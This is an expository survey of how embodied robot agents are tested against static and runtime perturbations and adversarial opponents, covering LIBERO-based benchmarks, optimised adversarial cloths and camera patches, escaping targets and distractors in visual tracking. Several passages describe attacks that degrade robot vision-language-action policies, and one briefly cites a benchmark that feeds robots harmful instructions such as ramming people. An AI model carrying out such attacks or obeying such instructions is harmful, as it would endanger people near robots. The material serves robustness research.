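# Testing embodied agents against adaptive opponents: what benchmarks measure and miss

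## Disturbances, opponents and the terms of an adversarial test

An embodied agent is a robot, or a simulated body in a physical scene, that senses and acts over time. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns what it has observed into its next action. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks, mostly in simulation, with a rule that defines success. An episode is one run of a task, from its starting state to success, failure or timeout, and the usual score is the share of episodes that succeed. Most benchmarks leave the scene undisturbed or add disturbances that serve no goal. A smaller group adds an opponent, another agent that chooses its actions to serve a goal that conflicts with the goal of the tested agent, whose robustness the benchmark measures.

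A robot dog has to follow a person through a building. *CoMaTrack* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) requires the dog to stay 1–3 metres from the person, keep the person in view and avoid collisions. A tester could change one thing at a time, either by dimming the lights before the dog sets off or by dropping a box in the corridor when the dog is halfway along it. The tester could instead add a second robot dog that tries to take the same place beside the person, or one trained over many practice runs purely to make the first dog fail. A benchmark could report a success rate for each of these four cases. The rates would look alike on a leaderboard but mean different things, which is easiest to see in symbols.

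### Four levels of disturbance

Write $\pi$ for the tested agent's policy and $U$ for its expected score, for example its probability of success.

Dimmer light is a static perturbation (level 1): a change to the scene, sensors, robot or instruction that the tester sets before the episode and then leaves fixed. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, describes such a change as an operator $\phi$ that takes a task $\mathcal{T}$ and some settings $\eta$ and returns an altered task. For the dog, $\eta$ could be the brightness of the corridor. The score is an average over settings drawn from some distribution $p$:

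$$J_1(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim p}\big[\,U(\pi;\ \phi(\mathcal{T};\eta))\,\big]$$

"Fixed" describes the rule behind the change, so a constant delay on every camera image would still be static, even though its effects build up as the dog walks.

The box in the corridor is a runtime perturbation (level 2). Here the change may depend on the history $h_t$, meaning everything that has happened in the episode up to step $t$. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* attaches a trigger function to each such change, which reads the history and determines when the change occurs. In slightly simplified notation, a rule $g_\eta$ picks the disturbance $d_t$ at each step (at most steps, nothing), and the score is again an average:

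$$d_t = g_\eta(h_t), \qquad J_2(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim p}\big[\,U(\pi;\ g_\eta)\,\big]$$

Suppose a box drops whenever the dog comes within two metres. It falls in the same way whether the dog steps over boxes or trips on them, because nothing in $g_\eta$ refers to whether the dog succeeds. This is true even if the drop looks malicious on video.

A second robot with its own goal calls for a different model, the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, as Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, recount. The scene has a state $s$. At every step each agent picks an action, $a$ for the tested agent and $b$ for the opponent, and the next state depends on the current state and both actions, possibly with some chance involved. Each agent also collects a reward, and tries to make the sum of its rewards large. A discount factor $\gamma$,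 between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. If the opponent follows a policy $\nu$, the tested agent's expected return is

$$U(\pi,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big]$$

A frozen opponent (level 3) has one learned policy $\nu_0$, which reacts to events within an episode but does not learn from the tested agent. The score at this level is $J_3(\pi) = U(\pi,\nu_0)$. The same formula applies to a scripted opponent, whose $\nu_0$ is a set of hand-written rules.

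Robots rarely see the full state. For example, a wall can hide the person a robot dog is following from its cameras. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) describes how each agent in a game with partial observation therefore acts on its own record of past observations and actions. The same paper defines a two-player game as zero-sum when the players' rewards add to zero, so one player gains what the other loses. The game with the rival dog does not quite fit that definition, because both dogs can walk within three metres of the same person and both can be rewarded for staying close. Games whose rewards need not add to zero are general-sum. The dog that exists only to cause failure plays a zero-sum game, because its reward is the tested dog's reward with the sign reversed.

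That dog is a targeted opponent (level 4), one that somebody trained or searched for specifically to beat the tested agent. In the ideal case the score is a minimum over every policy in the set $\mathcal{N}$ that the test allows:

$$J_4(\pi) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} U(\pi,\nu)$$

A best response is the policy that scores highest against one fixed policy. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best response is therefore the policy that minimizes the fixed policy's score. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) gives the standard reason for judging a policy this way. In many games no policy is best against every opponent, because performance depends on the opponent, so game theorists score each policy against "the opponent that makes it look the worst". Results at levels 3 and 4 can be opposite. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always chooses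 rock wins every round against a frozen opponent that always chooses scissors, but loses every round to a targeted one. A player who chooses at random, with equal probability for each move, is guaranteed an even score in expectation against any opponent. Randomness also matters in Littman's simplified soccer game, where in some positions a defender can block any predictable attacker forever, and only an attacker who moves at random is sure of an opening.

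In practice developers approximate the minimum by training, and a simple observation makes this feasible. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, hold the tested agent's policy fixed and fold it into the rules of the world. The opponent then faces an ordinary one-player learning problem, in which the next state depends on its own action and on an action sampled from the tested agent:

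$$T_\nu(s,b) = T(s,a,b), \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state. It is reasonable to assume that the tested agent is fixed, as Gleave and colleagues argue, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. Training the opponent may not reach the true minimum, so the resulting opponent $\hat\nu$ satisfies $U(\pi,\hat\nu) \geq J_4(\pi)$. A good score against a targeted opponent can therefore come from a robust agent or from a badly trained opponent.

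A frozen opponent can also be folded into the environment, which leaves the tested agent with a one-player problem. Mathematically, a frozen opponent therefore has more in common with the falling box than with the targeted opponent. At levels 1 to 3, the tester can finish building the test before knowing which agent will take it, whereas at level 4 the test depends on $\pi$.

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does not fit neatly into this scheme. It tests vision-language-action models, policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. The test varies the lighting, the orientation of objects and the position of a printed patch on the table, all of which stay fixed during the episode. It uses an optimiser to search for the settings that most degrade performance, rather than drawing them at random. This amounts to replacing the average in $J_1$ with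 a minimum over $\eta$. The perturbation is still static, since nothing in the scene reacts to the robot. The test therefore separates whether a disturbance can respond during the episode from whether it was selected to harm a particular agent's performance, two properties that the four levels tend to combine.

### Why an average does not bound the worst case

For any set of disturbances, an agent's worst score is at most its average score, and in general the average guarantees nothing more about the worst score. If a benchmark has ten equally weighted disturbances and an agent averages 95% success, the agent could be succeeding only half the time on one of them. With twenty disturbances and the same average, it could be failing every time on one. If the settings vary continuously, as brightness or angle of approach does, the average can be arbitrarily close to 100% even though the agent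 always fails at some setting.

Running more random episodes does little to reveal very rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A tester who runs a million random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) notes more generally that a tester needs at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$. In its example, a carmaker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles would have to drive at least 100 million miles to show by random driving that the car is safe enough to deploy.

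Rare failures are much more worrying when another agent can deliberately steer the scene toward them than when disturbances are random. If the dog loses the person only when another body crosses from the left just as the person turns a corner, a random sampler may never produce that moment, but an opponent that has found it can try to produce it in every episode.

If nobody in the building wants the dog to fail, an average over realistic conditions is closer to what its owner needs to know than the worst case is. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that worst-case training of classifiers is overly conservative, because a few rare perturbations drive the result. They propose a compromise, requiring good performance on all but a small fraction $\rho$ of perturbations. This seems sensible for lighting but is harder to justify when there is an opponent,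 who would look for the excluded perturbations. Adversarial search can also help estimate an average. Uesato and colleagues test difficult starting conditions more often than they would naturally occur, then weight each result by the ratio of its natural frequency to its frequency in the test. This gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate from far fewer episodes.

### The threat model

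The minimum in $J_4$ runs over a set of allowed policies, and the choice of that set largely decides the result. An opponent with no restrictions could stop the dog by sitting on it. A test therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the opponent wants, what it knows, what it can do and what resources it has. Carlini and colleagues list an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning in nearly the same way. Carlini and colleagues also give a reason unrelated to security, which is that without a threat model, a claim of robustness tends to be either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The claim "This dog can handle opponents" is trivially false if any opponent counts, and unfalsifiable if the dog's makers may rule out each successful opponent afterwards.

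For the robot dog, a usable threat model would settle at least the following:

- whether the opponent wins by delaying the tested dog or only by making it lose the person for good
- whether it sees through its own cameras or receives privileged information, meaning simulator data such as exact positions that its own sensors would not supply
- whether it can inspect the tested dog's network or only watch how the dog behaves
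- how fast it may move, and whether it may touch the other dog
- how many practice episodes it gets

Published threat models differ on these points. Gleave and colleagues let the opponent act only through its own body. It can stand somewhere inconvenient, but it cannot alter pixels in the tested agent's camera or, in their driving example, make a building disappear. It can sample the tested agent's actions without limit but never sees the network's weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend a stronger assumption for defences in general, that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, because secrecy tends not to last. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) instead limits what attackers perceive. They observe only part of the scene while the agents they attack receive the full state, which makes a successful attack more telling.

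Even a careful threat model doesn't establish how much of a low score is due to the tested agent's weaknesses. A second dog that blocks the only doorway will stop every follower, including a perfect one. Gleave and colleagues study only zero-sum games partly for this kind of reason, noting that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity like driving. The exploitability measure is meant to correct for this by comparing a policy's score against a best-responding opponent with the score an optimal policy would get in the same game.

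An adversary can also act through the robot's inputs, as when a person types "ram the people in your way." *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by manipulating the instruction or image that reaches the robot's model, with no opponent acting in the scene. A robot given a harmful instruction should refuse the task, whereas the dog with a rival in its path has a legitimate task and should finish it.

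### Three senses of "adaptive"

Papers often call their opponents adaptive, and the word has at least three meanings.

In the weakest sense, an adaptive opponent is one that reacts within an episode. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts an oblivious adversary, which like the weather is unaffected by what the player does, with an adaptive one that responds to the player's actions. An opponent with a fixed policy can be adaptive in this sense. For example, the rival dog in CoMaTrack-Bench, which Liu and colleagues call adaptive, runs a fixed policy in its most competitive version.

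A second meaning is that the opponent learns between episodes. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) formalises this with an adversary whose policy in episode $t$ is a function of the learner's last $m$ policies:

$$\nu^t = R(\pi^{t-m+1}, \ldots, \pi^t)$$

If the tested agent keeps the same policy for $m$ episodes in a row, the opponent settles on a fixed reply to it. Before that point, the order of the episodes matters, and a pooled success rate mixes results against several versions of the opponent. Comparing two agents is also harder, because replaying the opponent's moves against the first agent doesn't show how it would have responded to the second.

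In the study of attacks on image classifiers, "adaptive" describes when and how an attack was built. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reserves the term for an attack designed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. Such an attack need not react to anything while it runs. In *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues call these attacks "adapted" and use "self-adaptive" for attacks that adjust themselves by interacting with their target.

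These properties can occur in almost any combination. The dog trained to make another dog fail is adaptive in the third sense and usually in the first. It isn't adaptive in the second sense if its training stops before scoring begins, which is the simplest way to give every scored episode the same opponent. If the developers retrain the other dog to cope with this opponent, the opponent is no longer adaptive in the third sense by the standard of *Obfuscated Gradients*, and somebody has to build a new one against the retrained dog.

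## What perturbation tests measure

Most of the recent perturbation tests for robot arms build on one benchmark, LIBERO, released in 2023. In it, a simulated arm follows written instructions, such as to put the cream cheese in the basket, across four suites of ten tasks each. Current policies score close to the maximum. The best of the 17 policies that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares succeeded in 98.5% of undisturbed runs.

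Several newer benchmarks keep the tasks and change the conditions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou et al., 2025) varies the objects, their starting positions, the instruction and the surroundings. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) covers seven kinds of change, including camera angle and the arm's starting pose. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of an open vision-language-action model, averaged 69.6% on *LIBERO-Plus*, but its results ranged from 93.3% with new backgrounds to 31.9% with new starting poses. Both benchmarks use only static perturbations. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) adds runtime perturbations.

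### How LIBERO-Pro2.0 builds a disturbance

The benchmark has 22 static perturbations, such as swapping two objects, adding lookalikes, shifting a camera or delaying the robot's controls. Its 20 runtime perturbations each have a trigger tied to a phase of the task (approach, grasp, transport or placement). One moves the target plate or basket after the arm has picked up its object. Another holds the gripper open on the first grasp attempt and releases it once the arm has backed off about 7 cm or a time limit has passed, so a policy that tries again can still succeed. A third puts an obstacle on the arm's route but leaves another free.

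Applying the 42 perturbations to the 40 tasks and discarding combinations that make no sense gives 1,648 task variants. The evaluation set consists of two tasks drawn at random from each suite, which makes eight tasks with 335 variants. The other 32 tasks are left for training. The tested policies may have seen the eight original tasks in their own earlier training, so holding those tasks out of the benchmark's training set doesn't guarantee that they are new to the policies.

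If a perturbation makes a task impossible, failure is not evidence against the policy. The researchers therefore reviewed every variant in six rounds. In each round, they ran each variant twice with π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, and watched the videos. Over all six rounds, they watched 19,776 videos, totaling more than 82 hours. They checked that the perturbation occurred at the right moment and that the robot still had a feasible way to finish the task, and they corrected or removed variants that failed either check.

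The results give some independent support for this review. In the suite where the arm puts groceries in a basket, one perturbation blocks the area around the basket just before placement. Sixteen of the 17 policies failed every run, but LingBot-VA succeeded every time, which suggests that the test isn't broken.

The benchmark covers physics less thoroughly. It never varies mass, friction or stiffness, and it represents a dropped object by moving it to a reachable spot without simulating the fall.

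### What the falls in success mean

Average success fell for all 17 policies, by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points under static perturbations and by 16.7 to 32.5 points (mean 26.5) under runtime perturbations. Sixteen of the 17 lost more under the static set, so the levels of disturbance are not ordered by difficulty. For example, a camera that is set wrong from the start can lower success more than one that moves halfway through.

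The ranking of the policies also changed. FastWAM, a world-action model (a robot policy that draws on a learned model of how scenes change), beat π0.5 by 97.8% to 93.3% in undisturbed runs but trailed it by 70.1% to 73.8% under runtime perturbations. This is good evidence that undisturbed success predicts robustness poorly, but weaker evidence that π0.5 is the more robust policy. FastWAM was ahead in three of the six categories of runtime perturbation and lost mainly where objects or obstacles moved, a category with six of the 20 perturbations. Weighting the categories equally would cut π0.5's lead from 3.7 points to under 2. The average depends on which perturbations the test includes, and nobody knows how often each one happens in a real kitchen.

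Some static and runtime perturbations come in matched pairs, which let a tester compare the same kind of change before and during an episode. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the plate or basket started in a new place, but in only 29.2% when it moved after the grasp. The pattern reversed for camera changes, with 6.3% success for static changes and 60.8% for runtime ones. However, the two changes in a pair are not always the same size or duration. A static camera offset lasts the whole episode, whereas the runtime version can be a brief shake, so the camera result may reflect how long the fault lasted as much as when it began.

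High scores can also mislead, because a policy that ignores its instructions would pass any test that only rewords them. Rewording the instruction barely hurt most policies. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 97.1% with the original wording. But *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also describes policies that moved in nearly the same way when meaningless tokens replaced the instruction.

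The benchmark also combines perturbations, and some of the resulting success rates look too low. Five policies scored 69.6% to 87.5% with a tighter opening for the object and 86.7% to 99.2% with a recoloured object, but only 9.2% to 12.9% with both changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* takes this as a sign that robustness to single changes does not carry over to combinations. That may be right, but the three combinations it highlights all include the tighter opening, and five quite different policies all succeeded about one time in eight. This would also be expected if the combined change had made seven of the eight evaluation tasks impossible. The six rounds of review covered the 1,648 single-perturbation variants, so they do not rule this out.

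### Whether policies use what they see

A policy could fail after a runtime event because it doesn't use the new camera images, or because it uses them badly. To separate these, the authors ran five policies with live images and again with frozen ones, repeating the last image from before the event for about an eighth of a normal episode. They did the same without any event, because a frozen camera hurts anyway. Write $B_{\text{event}}$ for the success rate with live images minus the rate with frozen ones when the event happens, and $B_{\text{calm}}$ for the same difference when it does not. The extra benefit of live images after an event is

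$$G = B_{\text{event}} - B_{\text{calm}}$$

For OpenVLA-OFT, when the target object moves, this gives $(5.4 - 0.0) - (97.1 - 45.6) = -46.1$ points. This large negative value mostly reflects the policy's 5.4% success rate when the object moves, which freezing the camera could lower by at most 5.4 points. It doesn't prove that the policy ignores new images. Averaged over all 20 events, $G$ was negative for all five policies, from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT.

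The raw success rates are more informative. When the carried object was relocated as if dropped, π0.5 recovered in 65.3% of runs with live images and 19.4% with frozen ones, so it clearly used the new view. When an obstacle appeared on the route, it succeeded in 21.1% of runs with live images and 41.3% with frozen ones. Another policy, Cosmos Policy, succeeded in 9.0% with live images and 50.0% with frozen ones. Four of the five policies did better when they could not see the obstacle arrive. Perhaps the sight of an unfamiliar object disrupts these policies more than the object itself obstructs the arm. If so, an opponent might be able to make such a robot fail by stepping into view at a bad moment, without blocking it.

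### What a success rate hides

*Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a tilted camera leads the arm to drop a bowl and pick it up again. The run counts as a success because the bowl ends up on the plate. To measure what success scores leave out, the researchers recorded how successful runs changed under the *LIBERO-Plus* perturbations. Their metrics include duration, total gripper movement, path length and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which indicates how abruptly the arm moves.

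π0.5 and a newer open model, VLANeXt, look almost the same by success rate when the camera moves in the LIBERO-Spatial suite, and very different by how they succeed:

| Change relative to undisturbed runs | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Mean jerk of the gripper's path | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Total gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |
| Success rate under the perturbation | 69.7% | 68.0% |

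Across 63 combinations of model, suite and perturbation, larger drops in success correlated moderately with larger changes in behaviour (rank correlation 0.56 for gripper movement and 0.43 for mean jerk). Success rates therefore partly reflect quality of movement, but not well enough to replace measuring it.

These metrics cover only successful runs, which creates a selection problem. Under several perturbations, mostly milder ones such as changes of lighting, successful runs became more alike. Higham and colleagues suggest that the policy may have lost its ability to recover from a bad grasp, so messy runs that used to succeed now failed and dropped out of the sample. The remaining runs would then look cleaner because the policy had become worse. Reporting success and behaviour together partly guards against mistaking this for improvement, and also recording the behaviour of failed runs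 would help more.

### Fixed disturbances designed to do harm

Unlike the perturbations described so far, some are designed to defeat a policy. Some researchers use an optimiser, as in *Eva-VLA*, to find a printed pattern that disrupts the robot, then keep the pattern fixed while the robot works. Any large patterned object covers part of the scene and looks unfamiliar, so a fall in success might have little to do with the optimised design.

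Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RefCloth*, handle this with a series of controls. They ran each task from the same starting states with no tablecloth, with a plain one, and with an optimised one. They also made three random cloths with the same average and maximum colour change as the optimised cloth and nearly the same variation between neighbouring points. Average success over the four LIBERO suites was:

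| Condition | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cloth | 89.75% | 94.00% |
| Plain cloth | 75.75% | 92.75% |
| Random patterns (mean of three) | 56.00% | 86.42% |
| Optimised pattern | 13.25% | 49.00% |

In a test without controls, the optimised design would appear to cause a 76.5-point fall for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Fourteen of those points come from having any cloth on the table and about 20 more from the cloth having a busy pattern, which leaves 42.75 for the design itself. On the longest tasks, a plain cloth alone lowered π0 from 79% to 43%. For π0.5, the design accounts for 37.42 of the 45 points lost. The optimiser worked against a different policy, so these results measure how well a harmful design transfers, and an attack optimised directly against π0 or π0.5 might do better. All the tests took place in simulation, with no printed cloth.

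*Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a small patch inserted into the camera images. This is a different threat model because the attacker needs access to the video feed. With the patch present throughout, OpenVLA-OFT's success on the LIBERO-Goal suite fell from 94% to 20%. With a random patch of the same size in the same place, success was 95%. A benchmark that drew its patches at random would have found no weakness here, because it would have measured the average case rather than the worst case.

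They then tested whether the robot recovers once the patch is gone. They saved the simulator's state after the patch had affected the robot for about two seconds, removed the patch, and let the same policy continue with the same number of steps remaining. Two seconds of mistakes may make recovery difficult whatever caused them, so two of the controls had no patch and added errors directly to the robot's actions. In one, the errors matched the patch's in size but pointed in random directions. In the other, the errors also matched in size but kept the same direction throughout.

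On the LIBERO-Long suite, recovery was 100% after undisturbed running, 95.7% after a random patch, 89.9% after random errors and 87.0% after errors in a constant direction. After the optimised patch it was 36.2%, which is 50.7 points lower than after constant-direction errors (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3, from 69 matched episodes). So neither the size of the errors nor their persistence explains the damage, and Wu and colleagues say they have not identified what does. In every failed run the robot ran out of steps and no object left the workspace, so some of these runs might have succeeded with more time.

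LIBERO's standard snapshots leave out the gripper's internal command and some details of the scene, so two runs resumed from the same snapshot could diverge even if the tester changed nothing. Wu and colleagues had to save the missing values, a fix other testers may also need, and they checked that each resumed run reproduced the original exactly before comparing conditions.

### One agent proposing disturbances for another

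*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, November 2026) has a second agent choose the disturbances that the first agent faces. Unlike a patch optimiser, which produces its pattern once, the second agent keeps choosing disturbances as the first improves. Both agents are language models. The first, Bob, writes a program that controls the robot. The second, Alice, reads the program and the logs of its runs and looks for a weakness. If the program locates objects only at the start, for example, Alice can propose a scene in which an object moves later.

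Alice tries several candidate scenes and picks one where the program fails. Bob gets two attempts to repair the program. The repaired version replaces the old one only if it does better on the new scene and no worse on any earlier scene. After eight cycles, the researchers freeze the program.

Alice's reward for a scene depends on the program's success rate there before the repair, $s_0$, and two cycles later, $s_{\text{end}}$:

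$$U = (1 - s_0)\cdot \max(0,\ s_{\text{end}} - s_0)$$

A scene that raises the program's success rate from 20% to 90% earns $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. An impossible scene, where success starts and stays at zero, earns nothing. A purely hostile opponent would prefer the impossible scene, because its best result is a failure nobody can repair. The game is therefore general-sum, and Alice's incentives are closer to a demanding coach's than to an enemy's. The rule discourages the unwinnable scenes that human reviewers had to remove in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*.

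With Alice, three existing systems of Bob's kind improved their success rates by 13.7 to 19.9 points on perturbation benchmarks that neither agent had seen. In a smaller comparison on 12 tasks, the full version, which reads the code, gained 14.8 points, a version given only the logs gained 2.5, and random scenes changed almost nothing. Some of the benefit carried over to a real arm. When the target box moved during the task, success went from 0 of 20 trials to 20 of 20, and when the object was hidden from one camera, it went from 0 to 14.

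Alice is a real step towards an opponent because it selects disturbances for one particular program and adapts between episodes, with access to everything that program will do. Within an episode, though, Alice can't react to the robot, since each proposal is either a static change or an event that triggers once. The headline results come from fixed benchmarks run without Alice, so they show that the training helped, but not how much a new Alice could lower the finished program's score.

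### What a fixed list can establish

A fixed list is useful because everyone can run the same test. *RoboSeed* (2026), for example, took a model with 96.75% success on LIBERO and ran it once on each of the 10,030 variants in *LIBERO-Plus*, where it scored 80.03%. Another laboratory could repeat that test exactly, and could compare a different model with this one variant by variant. Contests partly lose this advantage, because an opponent's actions depend on the agent it faces.

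Fixed changes also suit diagnosis, since a tester can vary one thing by degrees. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of a version of the model GR00T N1.7 fell from 63% to 46% to 29% as the camera moved further, as one would expect if the model is sensitive to viewpoint. With distracting objects, its success rate rose from 72% to 78.5% to 81.5% as the supposed severity increased. Severity labels are the designers' guess at what is difficult, and designers should check them against results.

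Testers can also check each item's validity in advance. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) shortened 1,303 household instructions, turning "heat up the bread with the microwave" into "heat the bread", and kept a pair only if independent annotators all agreed that the task was the same and still unambiguous. Task success fell by a relative 19.65% across six agents. Because people had checked the pairs, unclear instructions are a less likely explanation for the drop.

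Developers can prepare for a published list of perturbations, which makes it a weaker test. Higham and colleagues note that VLANeXt's developers chose its design partly by trying many variants and keeping what scored best on *LIBERO-Plus*. By October 2026, a year after that benchmark appeared, *ΔWAM* (2026) had reached 87.8% on it. Some of this progress is surely real, but it may not carry over to other disturbances. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained partly on *LIBERO-Plus* data scored 59.2% on the static perturbations and 63.8% on the runtime ones, while a version trained only on the original suites scored 59.3% and 64.3%.

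Training on the right disturbance can work very well. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fine-tuned π0.5 on five of its own pairs of perturbations. On tasks left out of the fine-tuning, success with obstacles rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, though success with camera changes reached only 20.8%. The policy learned to get around an obstacle that always leaves a second route open and does not follow the arm into it. An opponent could close that route as soon as the arm turned towards it, which a fixed list of perturbations cannot test.

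## Opponents that contest or evade a tracking robot

In embodied visual tracking, a robot that sees only through its own cameras must keep a particular person or object in view, at a suitable distance, while both of them move. Unlike an arm that is finished once it has put a bowl on a plate, the robot has to keep succeeding until the episode ends. The opponent can be the target itself, trying to get away, or a third party that gets between the robot and the target.

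Recent tests report two scores alongside the success rate. The tracking rate is the share of time steps on which the robot is following properly, and the collision rate is the share of episodes in which it hits something. *TrackVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines proper following by the same 1–3 metre range that Liu and colleagues later required of their robot dog. Its model, also called TrackVLA, reached 85.1% success with a tracking rate of 78.6%. If success required proper following at every step, successful episodes would count in full towards the tracking rate, which could then hardly be lower than the success rate. So a robot can evidently stop following properly for a while and still pass. An opponent that interrupts the robot without defeating it may therefore lower the tracking rate but not the success rate.

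### Targets that learn to escape

Early learned trackers trained in simulation on targets whose paths developers had specified by hand, and they could fail on a target that moved differently. *AD-VAT*, which Fangwei Zhong and colleagues presented in 2019, replaced the hand-specified path with a second neural network, so the target learns to escape while the tracker learns to follow it. The design deliberately gives the target more information. The target receives the tracker's camera view and chosen action as well as its own view, and it also learns to predict the tracker's reward, while the tracker gets no comparable information about the target. The extra information makes the target a stronger training opponent than one that has to infer what the tracker can see.

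An escaping target can also serve as a test. Devo, Dionigi and Costante (2020), in *Enhancing Continuous Control of Mobile Robots for End-to-End Visual Active Tracking*, ran several trackers for 250 steps at a time in simulation and measured how often the target was in view. In one condition the target drove in circles, changing direction at random. In another it followed an escape policy learned with AD-VAT's method. The table compares the two at the same top speed, with 20 runs for each entry:

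| Tracker | Circling target in view | Escaping target in view |
|---|---|---|
| AD-VAT+ (a later version of AD-VAT) | 85% | 58% |
| C-VAT (Devo and colleagues' own tracker) | 99% | 90% |
| Hand-written controller that knows exact positions | 31% | 71% |

The escaping target was much harder than the circling one for AD-VAT+ but much easier for the hand-written controller, so an opponent's difficulty can depend heavily on the agent being tested. After watching the runs, Devo and colleagues concluded that the target was exploiting AD-VAT+'s inability to reverse and turn at the same time, which C-VAT can do. Much of AD-VAT+'s loss may therefore have had little to do with vision. The comparison was also uneven because the target had learned to escape from a tracker of AD-VAT+'s kind. This made it close to a targeted opponent for AD-VAT+, but only a frozen one for the other two.

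C-VAT trained only on stationary targets. A hand-written controller helped it early in training, and its test rooms had no obstacles, but it still shows that a tracker can cope with an opponent without practising against one.

### Distractors that help the target

In *Towards Distraction-Robust Active Visual Tracking*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2021) teamed the escaping target with one or more similar-looking distractors, which help it get away by hiding it or by drawing the tracker after them.

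The rewards depend on where everyone is as seen from the tracker. Agent $i$ is at distance $\rho_i$ and at angle $\theta_i$ from straight ahead, and the ideal place for the target is $(\rho^*, \theta^*)$. How far agent $i$ is from that place is

$$d_i = \frac{|\rho_i-\rho^*|}{\rho_{\max}} + \frac{|\theta_i-\theta^*|}{\theta_{\max}}$$

and the rewards at each step are

$$r_{\text{tracker}} = 1 - d_{\text{target}}, \qquad r_{\text{target}} = -r_{\text{tracker}}, \qquad r_{j} = r_{\text{target}} - d_j$$

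where $j$ is a distractor. The tracker and the target play a zero-sum game. A distractor shares the target's reward but pays for being far from the spot where the tracker expects the target. This draws it towards the centre of the tracker's view, where a lookalike does the most harm.

Every agent also loses a point when it collides with something. When the researchers removed this penalty, the distractors tended to surround the tracker and block it. This one reward term thus determined whether the tracker had to cope with confusing images or get through a crowd, and a tester could not have told which from its success rate alone.

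The agents first learned by self-play, competing against each other with access to exact positions. The tracker from this stage then taught a second tracker that saw only camera images. The tracker with exact positions kept track of the target in at least 98% of episodes, even late in training when distractors often appeared in its view. This is a useful check that the opponents did not make the task impossible, though the camera images may not always have contained enough information to succeed.

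Zhong and colleagues also trained two versions of the camera-based tracker. One practised against opponents saved at various stages of the self-play, and the other against agents that a script sent to random points. In a room with four scripted distractors, the two succeeded in 54% and 53% of episodes. Against a learned target with two learned distractors, they succeeded in 44% and 8%. A test with only scripted movers would have shown almost no difference between the two trackers. Some of the gap must come from familiarity, since the first tracker had practised against opponents from the same self-play as those in the test. But that doesn't explain why the second tracker's success rate fell from 53% to 8%, even with fewer distractors in the room.

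The researchers then froze each tracker and trained the opponents further against it, making them targeted opponents. All the trackers lost reward. DiMP, a general-purpose tracker that never lost its target in the same room without distractors, ended with a strongly negative score. In one pattern, the target turned on the spot while the distractors moved around it and hid it. When one distractor left, the tracker followed it instead of staying with the target.

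### Following people in EVT-Bench

These contests took place in UnrealCV, a set of worlds built with a game engine. The single-target test there has no opponent and no longer distinguishes between good trackers. TrackVLA succeeded in all 100 episodes, though it had not trained in those worlds. In *Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (2026), the tracker OA-VAT never lost the target in any of five scenes.

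Wang and colleagues built a larger test, EVT-Bench, in the Habitat 3.0 simulator. It has 100 simulated people and 804 scenes, mostly indoors, and the robot receives a written instruction. The test set contains 4,215 episodes in 101 scenes that do not appear in training, divided equally among three tasks:

- In single-target tracking, the instruction is as simple as "Follow the person."
- In distracted tracking, other people are present and the instruction describes the target's appearance in detail, for example by skin colour, suit and belt.
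- In ambiguity tracking, some of the others look identical to the target, and the instruction is deliberately vague, such as "Follow the first person you see."

The simulated people in EVT-Bench walk to a list of points in order, sometimes stopping, at 1.0–1.5 metres per second, and do not try to escape. They steer around one another and around obstacles, but their rules do not depend on whether the robot is succeeding. Lookalikes still make tracking hard. TrackVLA's success rate was 85.1% with a single target, 57.6% with distractors and 50.2% in the ambiguous task.

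### How CoMaTrack-Bench adds a rival

CoMaTrack-Bench, from March 2026, reuses the single-target episodes of EVT-Bench, with the same buildings, people and instructions. Liu and colleagues add a second robot dog to each episode, starting 0.5 metres ahead of the tested one. The second dog is an opponent in only one of three versions, where it follows the same person under a learned policy. In the other two, it stands still as an obstacle or moves at random.

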